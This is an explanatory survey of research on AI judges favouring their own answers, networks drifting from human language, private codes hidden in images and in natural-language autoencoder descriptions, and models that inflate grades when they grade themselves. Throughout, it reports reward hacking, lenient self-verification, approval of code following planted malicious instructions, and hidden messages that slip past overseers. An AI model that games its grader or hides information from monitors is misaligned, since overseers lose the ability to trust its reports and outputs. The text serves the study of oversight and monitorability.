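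One weakness of the method is that the two AI judges that decide which answers are equal may share tastes or mistakes. Three human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal classification in 79.8 per cent of deliberately difficult cases. The baseline also does not separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for a style it happens to use, such as bullet points. This distinction may not matter much for training, since either preference would reward the model for writing as it already does.

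Yang, Hu and colleagues reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent in four of the models that most favoured themselves. They made each model choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. Asking the judges to reason before giving a verdict did not reliably reduce the bias, and sometimes slightly increased it.

The layout of a conversation can make a model rate the same work more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions. In one setting, the user presented the work for review in a fresh conversation. In the others, the work appeared as the model's own earlier turn, or the model wrote and rated it in a single reply.

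Ratings of software patches were scored on how reliably they separated patches that passed their tests from those that failed, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn, and 0.89 when the rating was in the same reply as the patch. Ratings rose most for the incorrect patches. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

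Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The effect was much weaker for code that another model had written, so a developer who tests a judge on a fixed set of examples could miss the effect. Khullar and colleagues describe this as a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. Moving the work to a fresh conversation largely avoids it.

### What changing two words can fix

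A model can still recognise its own style in a fresh conversation. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to disguise that style by replacing a few words. Models read long passages, answered multiple-choice questions about them and gave a short reason for each answer. Each model then judged its own answer against a competitor's, in cases where exactly one was correct. The important cases were those where the judge's own answer was wrong.

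A separate model replaced two words in the judge's stated reason with synonyms but did not change the option the judge chose. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the competitor's correct answer. It excludes verdicts that changed when the order of the answers changed.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Still chose its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 66.5% |
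| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 68.6% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |

Swapping in two synonyms improved the judges' accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of the four still did worse than chance. The edits did not appear to work by making the answers worse, since human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples and the same edits had less effect on judges that had written neither answer. When Mahbub and Feng included cases in which the judge's own answer was right, overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three, most for DeepSeek-V3, which lost 2.8 points.

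Weaker self-recognition, to which Mahbub and Feng attribute the improvement, cannot fully explain it. When they asked Mistral-Small-24B which answer it had written, it was right only 8 per cent of the time, yet it preferred its own wrong answer in 73 per cent of the unedited cases.

Mahbub and Feng then tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge rewrote the competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference increased. They concluded that, with the difference in style gone, the judge was choosing the answer it agreed with. A model that misreads a passage when it answers a question is likely to misread it again when it grades the answer, however the answer is worded.

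## How do two networks trained to understand each other leave human language?

When two networks train together, each can adapt to the other, which a frozen judge cannot do. Researchers first studied this in communication games, where one network describes something and another, the listener, has to identify it. The reward depends only on whether the listener succeeds, so words can come to mean whatever the two networks converge on.

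### Two objects and two words

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the signalling game in 1969. Each round has four steps:

1. A speaker sees an object that the listener cannot see.
2. The speaker sends a message.
3. The listener guesses the object from the message alone.
4. Both earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose the object is equally likely to be a dog or a cat, and the only available messages are the words "dog" and "cat". In the swapped code, "cat" means dog and "dog" means cat.

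| Speaker | Listener | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uses English | Reads English | 1 |
| Uses the swapped code | Reads the swapped code | 1 |
| Uses English | Reads the swapped code | 0 |
| Says "dog" every time | Guesses dog every time | 0.5 |

English and the swapped code earn the same reward, because the reward depends only on whether the guess matches the object, whichever word was used. Both codes are therefore equilibria. Lewis's definition of a convention requires this kind of alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises a convention, in his sense, as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. It is arbitrary because another solution would have worked as well.

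Chance can determine which code two networks end up using. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes a simple kind of learning with urns. The speaker has an urn for each object, holding one ball for each word, and the listener has an urn for each word, holding one ball for each object. Both draw at random, and when the listener guesses the right object, each adds another ball of the kind it drew. Suppose there are two objects and two words. If the speaker happens to call the first dog "cat" and the listener guesses dog, the chance that the speaker will call the next dog "cat" rises from one-half to two-thirds, and so does the chance that the listener will read "cat" as dog.

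Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, cite a 2009 proof that two such learners eventually reach a perfect code in this smallest game. If the learners start with no preference, they are as likely to settle on the swapped code as on English. Hu and colleagues proved that with more objects and words, the learners can also get stuck on a flawed code, in which one word refers to two objects and another object has two words.

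Putting extra balls in the urns for the English code would make English the more likely outcome, and training a network on English text before the game has a similar effect. But a real network has thousands of words to choose from, and English may be a clumsy code for the particular task. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes two networks that learned from scratch to tell each other which of two photographs was the target. The networks did nearly as well when researchers replaced the photographs with random noise. Their messages had probably compared shallow features of the two images, such as brightness, and had no words for objects such as dogs.

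### Translation through a drifting language

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, tested whether a head start in English would last. One network translated French picture captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. Both had already learned ordinary translation from TED talks. In the game, the first network's reward was

$$r = \log p_B(\text{correct German} \mid \text{English message})$$

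where $p_B$ is the probability that the second network gives to the correct German caption. The second network trained at the same time, learning to produce the correct German from whatever message it received. Nothing in training compared the English with a human translation. The researchers had human translations of every caption, though, so they could measure how far the English had moved.

They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by the words and short phrases it shares with a human one. When both networks trained, the scores are averages of three runs.

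| Training | French to English | French through English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German network trains | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both train, no constraint | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both train, picture reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both train, fluency reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both train, both rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without constraints, the German improved by 8.2 points and the English lost 14.8. When the English stayed fixed, the German network still gained 6.1 points just by getting used to captions, so most of the improvement did not require drift. Letting the English change added only 2.1 more.

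For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the drifted message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The message didn't include "man", but the German network still wrote about an older man in a black shirt. It may have guessed, since men are common in captions. Guessing less easily explains one run in which the first network used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human translation had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words.

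The fluency reward added a second term to the first network's reward:

$$r = \log p_B(\text{correct German} \mid \text{message}) + \beta \log p_{LM}(\text{message})$$

Here $p_{LM}$ is the probability that a separate language model, trained on Wikipedia text, gives to the message. Rewarding this probability recovered 9.3 of the 14.8 lost points, but it favours any likely English sentence, even one about something else. Lee and colleagues give the example that networks could use the fluent sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. In practice, their networks overused common words and quotation marks, and omitted the colour of the old man's jacket.

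The picture reward, called visual grounding, used a network that matches captions to images. The reward was higher when the message matched the picture that the French caption described. This reward alone recovered only 1.8 BLEU points, partly because broken English scores poorly on BLEU even when its content is right. Adding it to the fluency reward recovered another 2.0 points. With a language model trained on image captions instead of Wikipedia, the two rewards together brought the English score to 26.24, less than a point below where it started.

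Both constraints anchor the messages to something outside the pair. They also improved the German output, so the task had not required the unconstrained pair to abandon English. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the networks had to search.

### Fluent, accurate and still misread

A message can pass both of these checks and still mislead a human reader. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) found this in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, where a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny, so that a listener could pick it out. Most of the speakers first learned from human captions and then trained on whether the listener picked the right scene. The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds of drift.

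| Kind of drift | What changes | How they measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | The message stops being grammatical English | Its log-probability under an ordinary language model | "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated |
| Semantic | The words no longer fit the picture | Its log-probability under a model that also sees the picture, and word overlap with human captions | "tree" for the ground |
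| Pragmatic | A person takes the message differently from the trained listener | The trained listener's success minus a human listener's | "Mike has a hat", when it is true of both pictures |

The KL penalty worked well against the first two kinds. Reward training lowered the average log-probability of a message from −8.6 to −442 without the penalty, but only to −11.8 with it. The penalty did less to help humans understand the messages, as the results on the harder picture pairs show.

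| Speaker | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Caption model with no game training | 77% | 78% |
| Game training, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Game training with KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Trained from scratch, no English | 98% | 50% |

The speaker trained with the KL penalty wrote mostly passable English. Its partner understood it slightly better than it understood the plain caption model, but people understood it worse. The speaker trained without any English did best with its partner, but people who played with it did no better than chance.

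Lazaridou and colleagues isolated pragmatic drift by restricting a speaker to captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was fluent and true, and the speaker could only choose which one to send. At first, the researchers kept both networks' image-processing layers fixed, and only the part of the speaker that chose the caption and the rest of the listener learned from the reward. The listener identified the target 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When the researchers let the image-processing layers learn too, the listener's success rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88.

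In one round the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the partner chose correctly. The pair might have been using the sentence to mean a yellow hat, or a picture with darker pixels. If each human figure is based on about 400 guesses, as in the main experiment, chance could just about explain the four-point fall. Chance is less likely to explain the partner's eight-point rise. Better captions probably don't explain it either, because they would have helped people too.

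Measuring pragmatic drift requires someone outside the pair to attempt the task, because the drift is measured by the gap between the partner's score and an independent score. A language model that checks the grammar or an image model that checks whether the sentence is true can't detect this gap.

Freezing the listener helps somewhat. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one listener on well-chosen human captions, fixed its weights and used it to reward new speakers. People then understood the KL-penalised speaker 75 per cent of the time, up from 69. For a speaker that picked from 20 captions written by a frozen caption model, the figure rose from 81 to 86 per cent, but the frozen listener understood that speaker 93 per cent of the time. The remaining gap may be ordinary reward hacking. A third speaker, which kept training on captions during the game, did slightly worse with people after training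 with the frozen listener.

### Why some adaptation is useful

These results might suggest that partners should adapt to each other as little as possible. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, found that this goes too far. They studied a version of the signalling game in which the listener gives a probability to every possible object, and the loss, which both networks try to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right one. They proved that this loss splits exactly into two terms:

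$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m) \,\|\, \rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right]$$

The first is the information term. It measures how uncertain the object $X$ remains once the message $M$ is known, and it is zero if every message refers to only one object. The second is the co-adaptation term. It measures how far the actual listener's probabilities $\rho$ are from those of an ideal listener $\rho^*$ that knows the speaker's habits perfectly:

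$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{p(x)\,\pi(m \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,\pi(m \mid x')}$$

where $p(x)$ is how common object $x$ is and $\pi(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the speaker uses message $m$ for it.

Suppose that in the two-word game the speaker always uses the swapped code and the listener is 90 per cent confident in the English meanings. The messages are unambiguous, so the information term is zero. The listener gives the right object a probability of only 0.1, so the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, all of it co-adaptation. The speaker can remove this loss by returning to English, or the listener can by learning the swapped code, and nothing in the formula favours either change.

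The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation term, while the speaker trains on both. To measure the two terms separately, Rita and colleagues froze a speaker and trained a fresh listener on its messages until the listener was close to ideal. They used the fresh listener's remaining loss to estimate the information term, and the original listener's extra loss over the fresh one to estimate the co-adaptation term.

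Their networks described objects with six attributes, each of which could take ten values, and trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information term soon fell to nearly zero, both for those objects and for new ones. The co-adaptation term kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. It had overfitted, meaning that the pair's understanding of the training messages did not carry over to new ones.

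Rita and colleagues then gradually removed the co-adaptation term from the speaker's training, while the listener continued to learn normally. Accuracy on new objects fell by about 15 percentage points. A speaker trained only to avoid ambiguity can give every object an arbitrary label. Training it to also suit a listener that is still learning favors regular messages, because they are easier to learn.

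That pressure weakens once the listener has memorised the training messages. The researchers therefore replaced the listener after every update to the speaker, and trained each new one only until it stopped improving on objects held back from training. Accuracy on new objects rose from 58 to 95 per cent. Training each new listener for too few or too many steps gave worse results. Replacing listeners takes a lot of computation, but simpler changes that made a single listener less prone to memorising raised accuracy to as much as 87 per cent. The method also helped with photographs, mainly when data were scarce. With 1 per cent of a set of celebrity faces, accuracy rose from 39 to 69 per cent, compared with 94 to 97 per cent on the full set.

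None of these networks started with a human language, and people can find a regular code just as unintelligible as an irregular one. The accuracy figures are for new listeners that had first learned the code from thousands of examples. Adapting to a partner can make a code easier to learn, but the code won't become English without an anchor to English. Researchers have also tried replacing learners over several generations and giving each speaker many partners.

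### What moves a large language model away from English

Today's language models start with far more English than the networks of 2019 and 2020, yet they can still drift. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer and earn reward only if the final answer is correct. The same weights write and read the reasoning, so nothing else has to understand it. They proved that this reward sets no upper limit on how far the reasoning can move from human language. Training on a fixed set of worked solutions does limit this drift.

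The researchers tested three small models on school maths problems. Other models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to predict the answer. For Llama and Gemma, this was harder after reward training than after training on worked solutions, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference. Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-training runs also had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than models from separate runs on worked solutions did, which suggests that each run had drifted in its own direction. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and the experiment used only one dataset.

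Sullivan and Koller also proved that any cap on drift limits the reward a model can reach. But some drift may be harmless, because their measure covers the final answer as well as the reasoning. A model that becomes almost certain of the right answer counts as drifting, even if all its reasoning is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller reply that on a problem most people get wrong, a correct answer that follows human-style faulty reasoning would mean the words had changed meaning. But a model could also find correct reasoning and explain it clearly. In the translation game, the constraints improved both the English and the German.

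Conversation alone does not reliably produce a private convention. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents describe abstract shapes to each other over many rounds. People who play this game gradually shorten their descriptions and settle on labels that other pairs do not share. The GPT-5 pairs succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds, but their descriptions stayed long. Agents from different pairs matched each other's wording as closely as real partners did, so the partners' similar wording probably came from the model's existing habits and the task.

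The result changes when messages use up limited time and the agents can discuss how to shorten them. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent saw the symptoms of a fictional alien patient and another had the treatment instructions. Every character they sent used up time. In some runs, the agents could also talk freely between rounds about what had gone wrong. *GlossoGen* measured the perplexity of their messages, which is higher when an English language model finds a text less predictable. Across pairs of GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 agents, perplexity averaged about 320 when they had plenty of time and no discussion, and about 1,700 when they had little time but could discuss. Abbreviation alone would raise perplexity, but the agents also built codes with their own grammar, which people could not read, without any change to their weights.

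## Can a private code hide inside readable text?

The codes that agents built in *GlossoGen* were easy to notice because people could not read them. A code is much harder to notice when the message still looks like an ordinary picture or reads like ordinary English. The pragmatic drift in the caption experiments was a small case of this, since "Mike has a hat" conveyed more to a trained listener than to a person. Researchers have found other cases in systems not built as communication games.

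### Two precedents

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied a pair of networks that translate between two kinds of image. One turned aerial photographs into maps, and the other turned maps back into photographs. Training pushed the maps to look like real maps, and it also penalised the pair for any difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction:

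$$\|G(F(x)) - x\|$$

where $F$ makes the map and $G$ makes the new photograph. An honest map can't bring this error near zero, because one map fits many photographs, with different roof colours or trees in different places. The networks reduced it almost to zero anyway. In one example, a white roof with a pattern of black dots became a plain grey patch on the map, and then the dots reappeared in the reconstruction.

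The first network had stored the dots in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. When Chu and colleagues added noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to see, the reconstruction changed almost as much as it did under far stronger noise. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

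The objective required the map to contain the information, but not where a person would notice it. This kind of hiding is also hard to prevent. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports that flipping, recolouring and distorting images during training did not stop a similar system from hiding information, and that adding noise helped only somewhat. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) reports more success with a filter that removes the finest detail before the second network receives the image.

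*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the same problem in text. A selector network picks a few words from a passage, and a predictor network guesses the passage's label from those words alone. The selected words are supposed to explain the label. But the pair can get a perfect score if the selector picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. On a negative beer review containing "pretty gross" and "swamp water", one selector instead picked a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no".

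This objective rewarded short selections that were sufficient to predict the label, but it did not penalize leaving informative words unselected, so the selection could omit the real reasons for the label. The proposed remedy adds a third network, trained to predict the label from the unselected words, and rewards the selector when that network does badly. With this addition, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" from the same review.

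### How a natural language autoencoder trains

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, use the writer-and-reader arrangement to describe what is happening inside a language model. Researchers hope to learn from these descriptions what the model's own output leaves out, such as whether it represents a situation as a test. If the writer and reader shared a private code, researchers could miss that information when they read the descriptions.

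The system uses three copies of one language model. The target copy stays frozen and supplies the activations. The writer receives a single activation in its prompt, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reader has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. The loss is the squared error of the round trip, averaged over activations and descriptions:

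$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\|h - R(z)\|^2\right]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ a description that the writer produces for it, and $R(z)$ the reader's reconstruction. The reader learns by ordinary regression, since the correct output is known. The writer learns by reinforcement learning, from eight descriptions of each activation in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the same recipe to another model.

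Researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reader that always returned this average would score 0, and a perfect reader would score 1. If the pair's error is 30 per cent of the error from always returning the average, the pair scores 0.7.

When the writer and reader start as plain copies of the target, the writer produces nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. In some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' early runs from this start, the text degenerated into garble while the reconstruction improved. They therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text that broke off at a random point and summarized the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The writer then learned to produce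 these summaries from the activation at the break, and the reader learned to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gave a share of about 0.3 to 0.4.

Joint training, with a KL penalty on the writer, then raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude models. The reference model for this penalty is the writer as it was just after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

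The descriptions contained many mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in them against the original text, and claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. One description of a couplet about a hungry rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the partner's reconstruction score kept improving.

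Other independent scores did rise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they knew something that the activation should contain. The descriptions revealed more of it as training went on, although one score rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. The descriptions also helped an outsider, an AI auditor that Anthropic asked to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model without access to that model's training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3 per cent without them.

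### What paraphrasing can and cannot reveal

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a hidden code directly. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the paragraphs or translated them into French, then gave the result to the reader. If the pair had stored information in exact wording or word order, as the image networks stored it in faint pixels, the reconstruction should have failed. It got only slightly worse, and the drop in quality did not grow during training. Rewriting a description to remove contradictions, or cutting it to two or three sentences, hurt reconstruction much more, but those changes also remove content.

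Another experiment suggests that the reader takes at least some words in their usual sense. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description of the couplet and changed related words to match. They had the reader convert both versions into activations, then added the difference to the target model's activation. In roughly half the attempts, the target model changed its planned rhyme to fit "mouse".

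These results are evidence against a code in the wording, but weaker evidence against a code in the claims. Suppose a writer uses "market" whenever the text is about a forest, and the reader has learned to take it that way. A paraphrase might change "market" to "bazaar", and a French translation would use "marché", but the false claim would remain, and the reader might still understand it to mean a forest.

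The reconstruction score cannot rule this out either. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives a short proof. Let $W$ be the writer, $R$ the reader and $\sigma$ any consistent swap of one text for another. If the writer applies the swap and the reader undoes it, the round trip is

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ W) = R \circ W$$

so every reconstruction is exactly what it was before. This is the swapped code of the signalling game on a larger scale. The warm start makes a wholesale swap unlikely, and Denamganaï allows that good reconstruction and truthful descriptions may still go together in the systems that training actually produces.

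Denamganaï cites an experiment in which the warm start used deliberately false summaries. The resulting pair explained 68 per cent of the variance, against 70 per cent for a normal pair, but a judge found only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent for the normal pair. Šekrst and Geld suggest this is possible because a description can identify an activation without being true of it. If a description mentions words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", the reader may need nothing else to identify the activation. The writer could then add a false claim, such as that the model has decided to soften bad news, without lowering the score.

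### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims. The method changes one claim in a description to a false or different alternative, leaves everything else alone, and measures how far the reconstruction score falls. The score is adjusted so that 0 is the level of mismatched pairs and 1 is perfect. If the fall exceeds a threshold, usually 0.05, the reconstruction depends on the claim. Comparing this with whether the claim is true gives four possibilities:

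| | Reconstruction depends on it | Reconstruction does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Useful information | Correct, but the score gives it no support |
| **Claim is false** | Possible private code | Invented detail that costs nothing |

To know exactly which claims were true, Dingeto trained small language models on 120,000 artificial stories. Each story fills a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, in that order. The activation comes from a point between the object and the activity, so it cannot contain the activity or the ending.

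In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The writer's description, which scored 0.94, contained these claims:

| Claim | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| The place is a market | No | 0.10 |
| The object is a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| The activity is painting | No | 0.14 |
| The ending involves a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three claims, all of them false. "Painting" mattered most, even though the activation held no information about the activity. The reader must have learned something else from the word. The slot has eight possible words, so it can carry up to three bits of information about anything useful to the pair.

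Dingeto found this kind of false wording in all five runs with standard training, three on these stories and two on marketplace stories. In the affected slots, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

The false wording could still have been a convention that any reader would learn from the templates. Dingeto tested this with a small instance of cross-play, replacing the reader with one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. With the original reader, the reconstruction depended on 53 to 89 per cent of the claims in the coded slots. With the outside reader, this fell to 8 to 23 per cent. The reconstruction still depended on true claims, which a reader that was simply worse should also have used less. The pattern held when the outside reader had trained on differently worded templates.

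Other work that Dingeto cites has found that language models can also learn to hide messages from an overseer when their incentives favour it, but nothing in this training rewarded concealment. The pair received a score for reconstruction and used whatever words were available.

The artificial stories can show that the standard recipe is enough to produce a private code, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in large models. The toy writer has to fill every slot with a word from a short list, even when it has nothing to report, so some words are free for other uses. A writer that produces open-ended English can leave out an empty claim and use the space for something informative.

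### The released models

Dingeto got a different result on a real system, auditing 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. The descriptions scored 0.84 on average, but the reconstruction score depended on only about 2 per cent of the claims, or roughly 32 of them.

The score depended mainly on the description's general meaning. Paraphrasing lowered it from 0.84 to 0.75, while masking the content words lowered it to 0.04. Many of the details probably weren't in the activation, since simple classifiers that read it directly were only about a third as good at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general topic.

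The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because even when Dingeto knew that the activation contained a topic, the method detected it only 28 per cent of the time. The result also depends on careful editing. One editing model that Dingeto tried often changed more than the intended claim, which made the apparent dependence about seven times as high. The reported figures come from a different model, whose edits were valid in 99.3 per cent of cases.

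Denamganaï tested the same Qwen system, along with one for Gemma-3-12B, by having each system's reader interpret the other's descriptions. The reader had to pick a true account of a conversation from a set with up to eight false ones, each changing one or two claims. On Qwen's descriptions, Gemma's reader did no worse than Qwen's own, which had trained with the writer. On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reader did better than Qwen's when the accounts appeared in their original wording, which Denamganaï takes as a sign of private conventions. However, both results would also fit the simpler explanation that Gemma's reader, built from the larger model, is better at reading any description.

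Even without a code, the descriptions conveyed details poorly. A language model used them to choose an account, and its performance was scaled so that 0 per cent matched its result with a description of some other conversation and 100 per cent was a perfect score. It reached 12 per cent with Qwen's descriptions, about 25 per cent with Gemma's, and 92 to 100 per cent with the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which of several conversations an activation came from, the kind of task that training for reconstruction rewards.

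### Changing the model instead of the reader

Dingeto tried to fix this in the Qwen system by rewarding the writer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose because the writer merged and repackaged its sentences, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement.

Dingeto's own proposal, called RECAP, trains the target model so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. During training, simple linear classifiers try to predict those facts from the activation, and their error becomes part of the model's loss:

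$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

The number $w$ sets how much influence the classifiers have. They read the activation directly and get their answers from outside the system, so no text passes between the activation and the classifiers in which a code could form. On the artificial stories, new writers trained on the resulting models stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared in all five runs. Ordinary language prediction became only negligibly worse.

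The results were less clear-cut on Pythia-160M, a small model that had already trained on general text. New classifiers could read 64 chosen words from its activations well, with little or no measurable harm to the model's performance. With 512 words, its perplexity rose by roughly 15 to 22 per cent. The writer also conveyed only part of what was there. About 44 to 46 per cent of the words it listed as being in the text were correct, compared with 6 per cent for a model without RECAP. The reconstruction still depended on many false words. The share of words it depended on exceeded the share that were true by 33 percentage points, down from 42.

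This makes the classifier more useful in practice than the description. A classifier on the RECAP model ranked a true claim by the writer about the chosen words above a false one 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent on the ordinary model. The RECAP classifier kept most of this accuracy when Dingeto edited true claims into the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen list.

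The method also has to be part of the target model's training, including any later training. After 250 steps of further training without the extra classifiers, accuracy at identifying one of 64 words from the activation fell from 99 to 32 per cent. Applying the classifiers at every tenth step kept accuracy at 89 per cent. Even then, a fact that can be read from the activations may have little effect on the model's behaviour. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's output barely changed.

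## What happens when a language model and its grader are trained together?

Training can change the standard that a language model uses to grade answers, because that standard isn't tied to a fixed target. When a writer and reader are scored on reconstruction, the target is the activation they have to reconstruct, which training doesn't change.

### Two ways to raise the same reward

Suppose a model satisfies 60 per cent of the items on its checklists and grades every item correctly, so its average reward is 0.60. It can raise its reward to 0.80 by satisfying 80 per cent of the items, or by giving the same answers as before and marking half of the items it fails as satisfied.

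If one set of weights $\theta$ writes and grades the answers, the average reward on a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\theta(x,y)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes answer $y$ and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the grade it gives that answer. By the product rule, a small change in the weights affects the reward through two sums:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r_\theta \nabla \pi_\theta + \sum_y \pi_\theta \nabla r_\theta$$

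The first sum makes answers with high grades more likely, and the second raises the grades of answers the model already writes. The second sum is zero if the verifier is frozen. Many training algorithms calculate only the first sum. But if the model and verifier share weights, these algorithms still change the verifier, which can become more lenient as a side effect. Using separate weights gives some protection, because the verifier then becomes lenient only if its own training favours approval.

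### The verifier that approves everything

Dash and colleagues tested this with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit or a banned word. They trained Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere, on its own checklist grades. They then measured its performance on IFEval, a test of 541 prompts with a rule-based checker that played no part in training. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9 per cent to 55.1 per cent by step 400. They call this failure "always-yes collapse", in which the model, acting as grader, passes almost every checklist item whether or not the answer satisfies it. All answers to a prompt then earn about the same reward, so training does little to favour the better ones.

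They give two causes. The first is correlated priors, meaning that the answers a model is most likely to write are also the ones it is most likely to overrate. As a result, a verifier that does well on a standard test can still do badly on the model's own output. The second is gradient coupling, the problem in the equation above, where a single update can either improve the answers or make the grading more lenient.

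Their remedy changes the training objective to

$$J = J_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{part}}$$

where $J_{\text{gen}}$ is the checklist reward for answers. The term $J_{\text{ver}}$ rewards correct grading on two kinds of example. Some are answers with known labels for each checklist item. Others are replayed from the model's own recent answers, which the verifier grades several times. An item gets the label "yes" if at least 75 per cent of the votes are yes and "no" if at most 37.5 per cent are, and items in between are left out. With three votes, a "yes" label has to be unanimous.

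The last term, $J_{\text{part}}$, penalises yes votes on answers that failed at least one item. This directly discourages leniency, but it also penalises correct yes votes on the items those answers did satisfy, which may be why a smaller penalty worked better.

| Self-grading run, after 100 steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.5, three votes | 74.8% |
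| Labelled examples, penalty weight 0.1, three votes | 75.6% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, three votes | 76.3% |
| Labelled and replayed examples, eight votes | 77.0% |

With 541 test prompts, differences of a point or so between rows may be due to chance. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the remedy would still work at step 400, when the unprotected model had lost 19 points. All four runs used labelled examples, so the replayed examples and the penalty may not be enough without them. The gains are much smaller than those from a stronger outside verifier. When GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B graded the checklists, Command R7B reached 84.2 or 85.0 per cent respectively after 500 steps.

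### Do models inflate their own grades?

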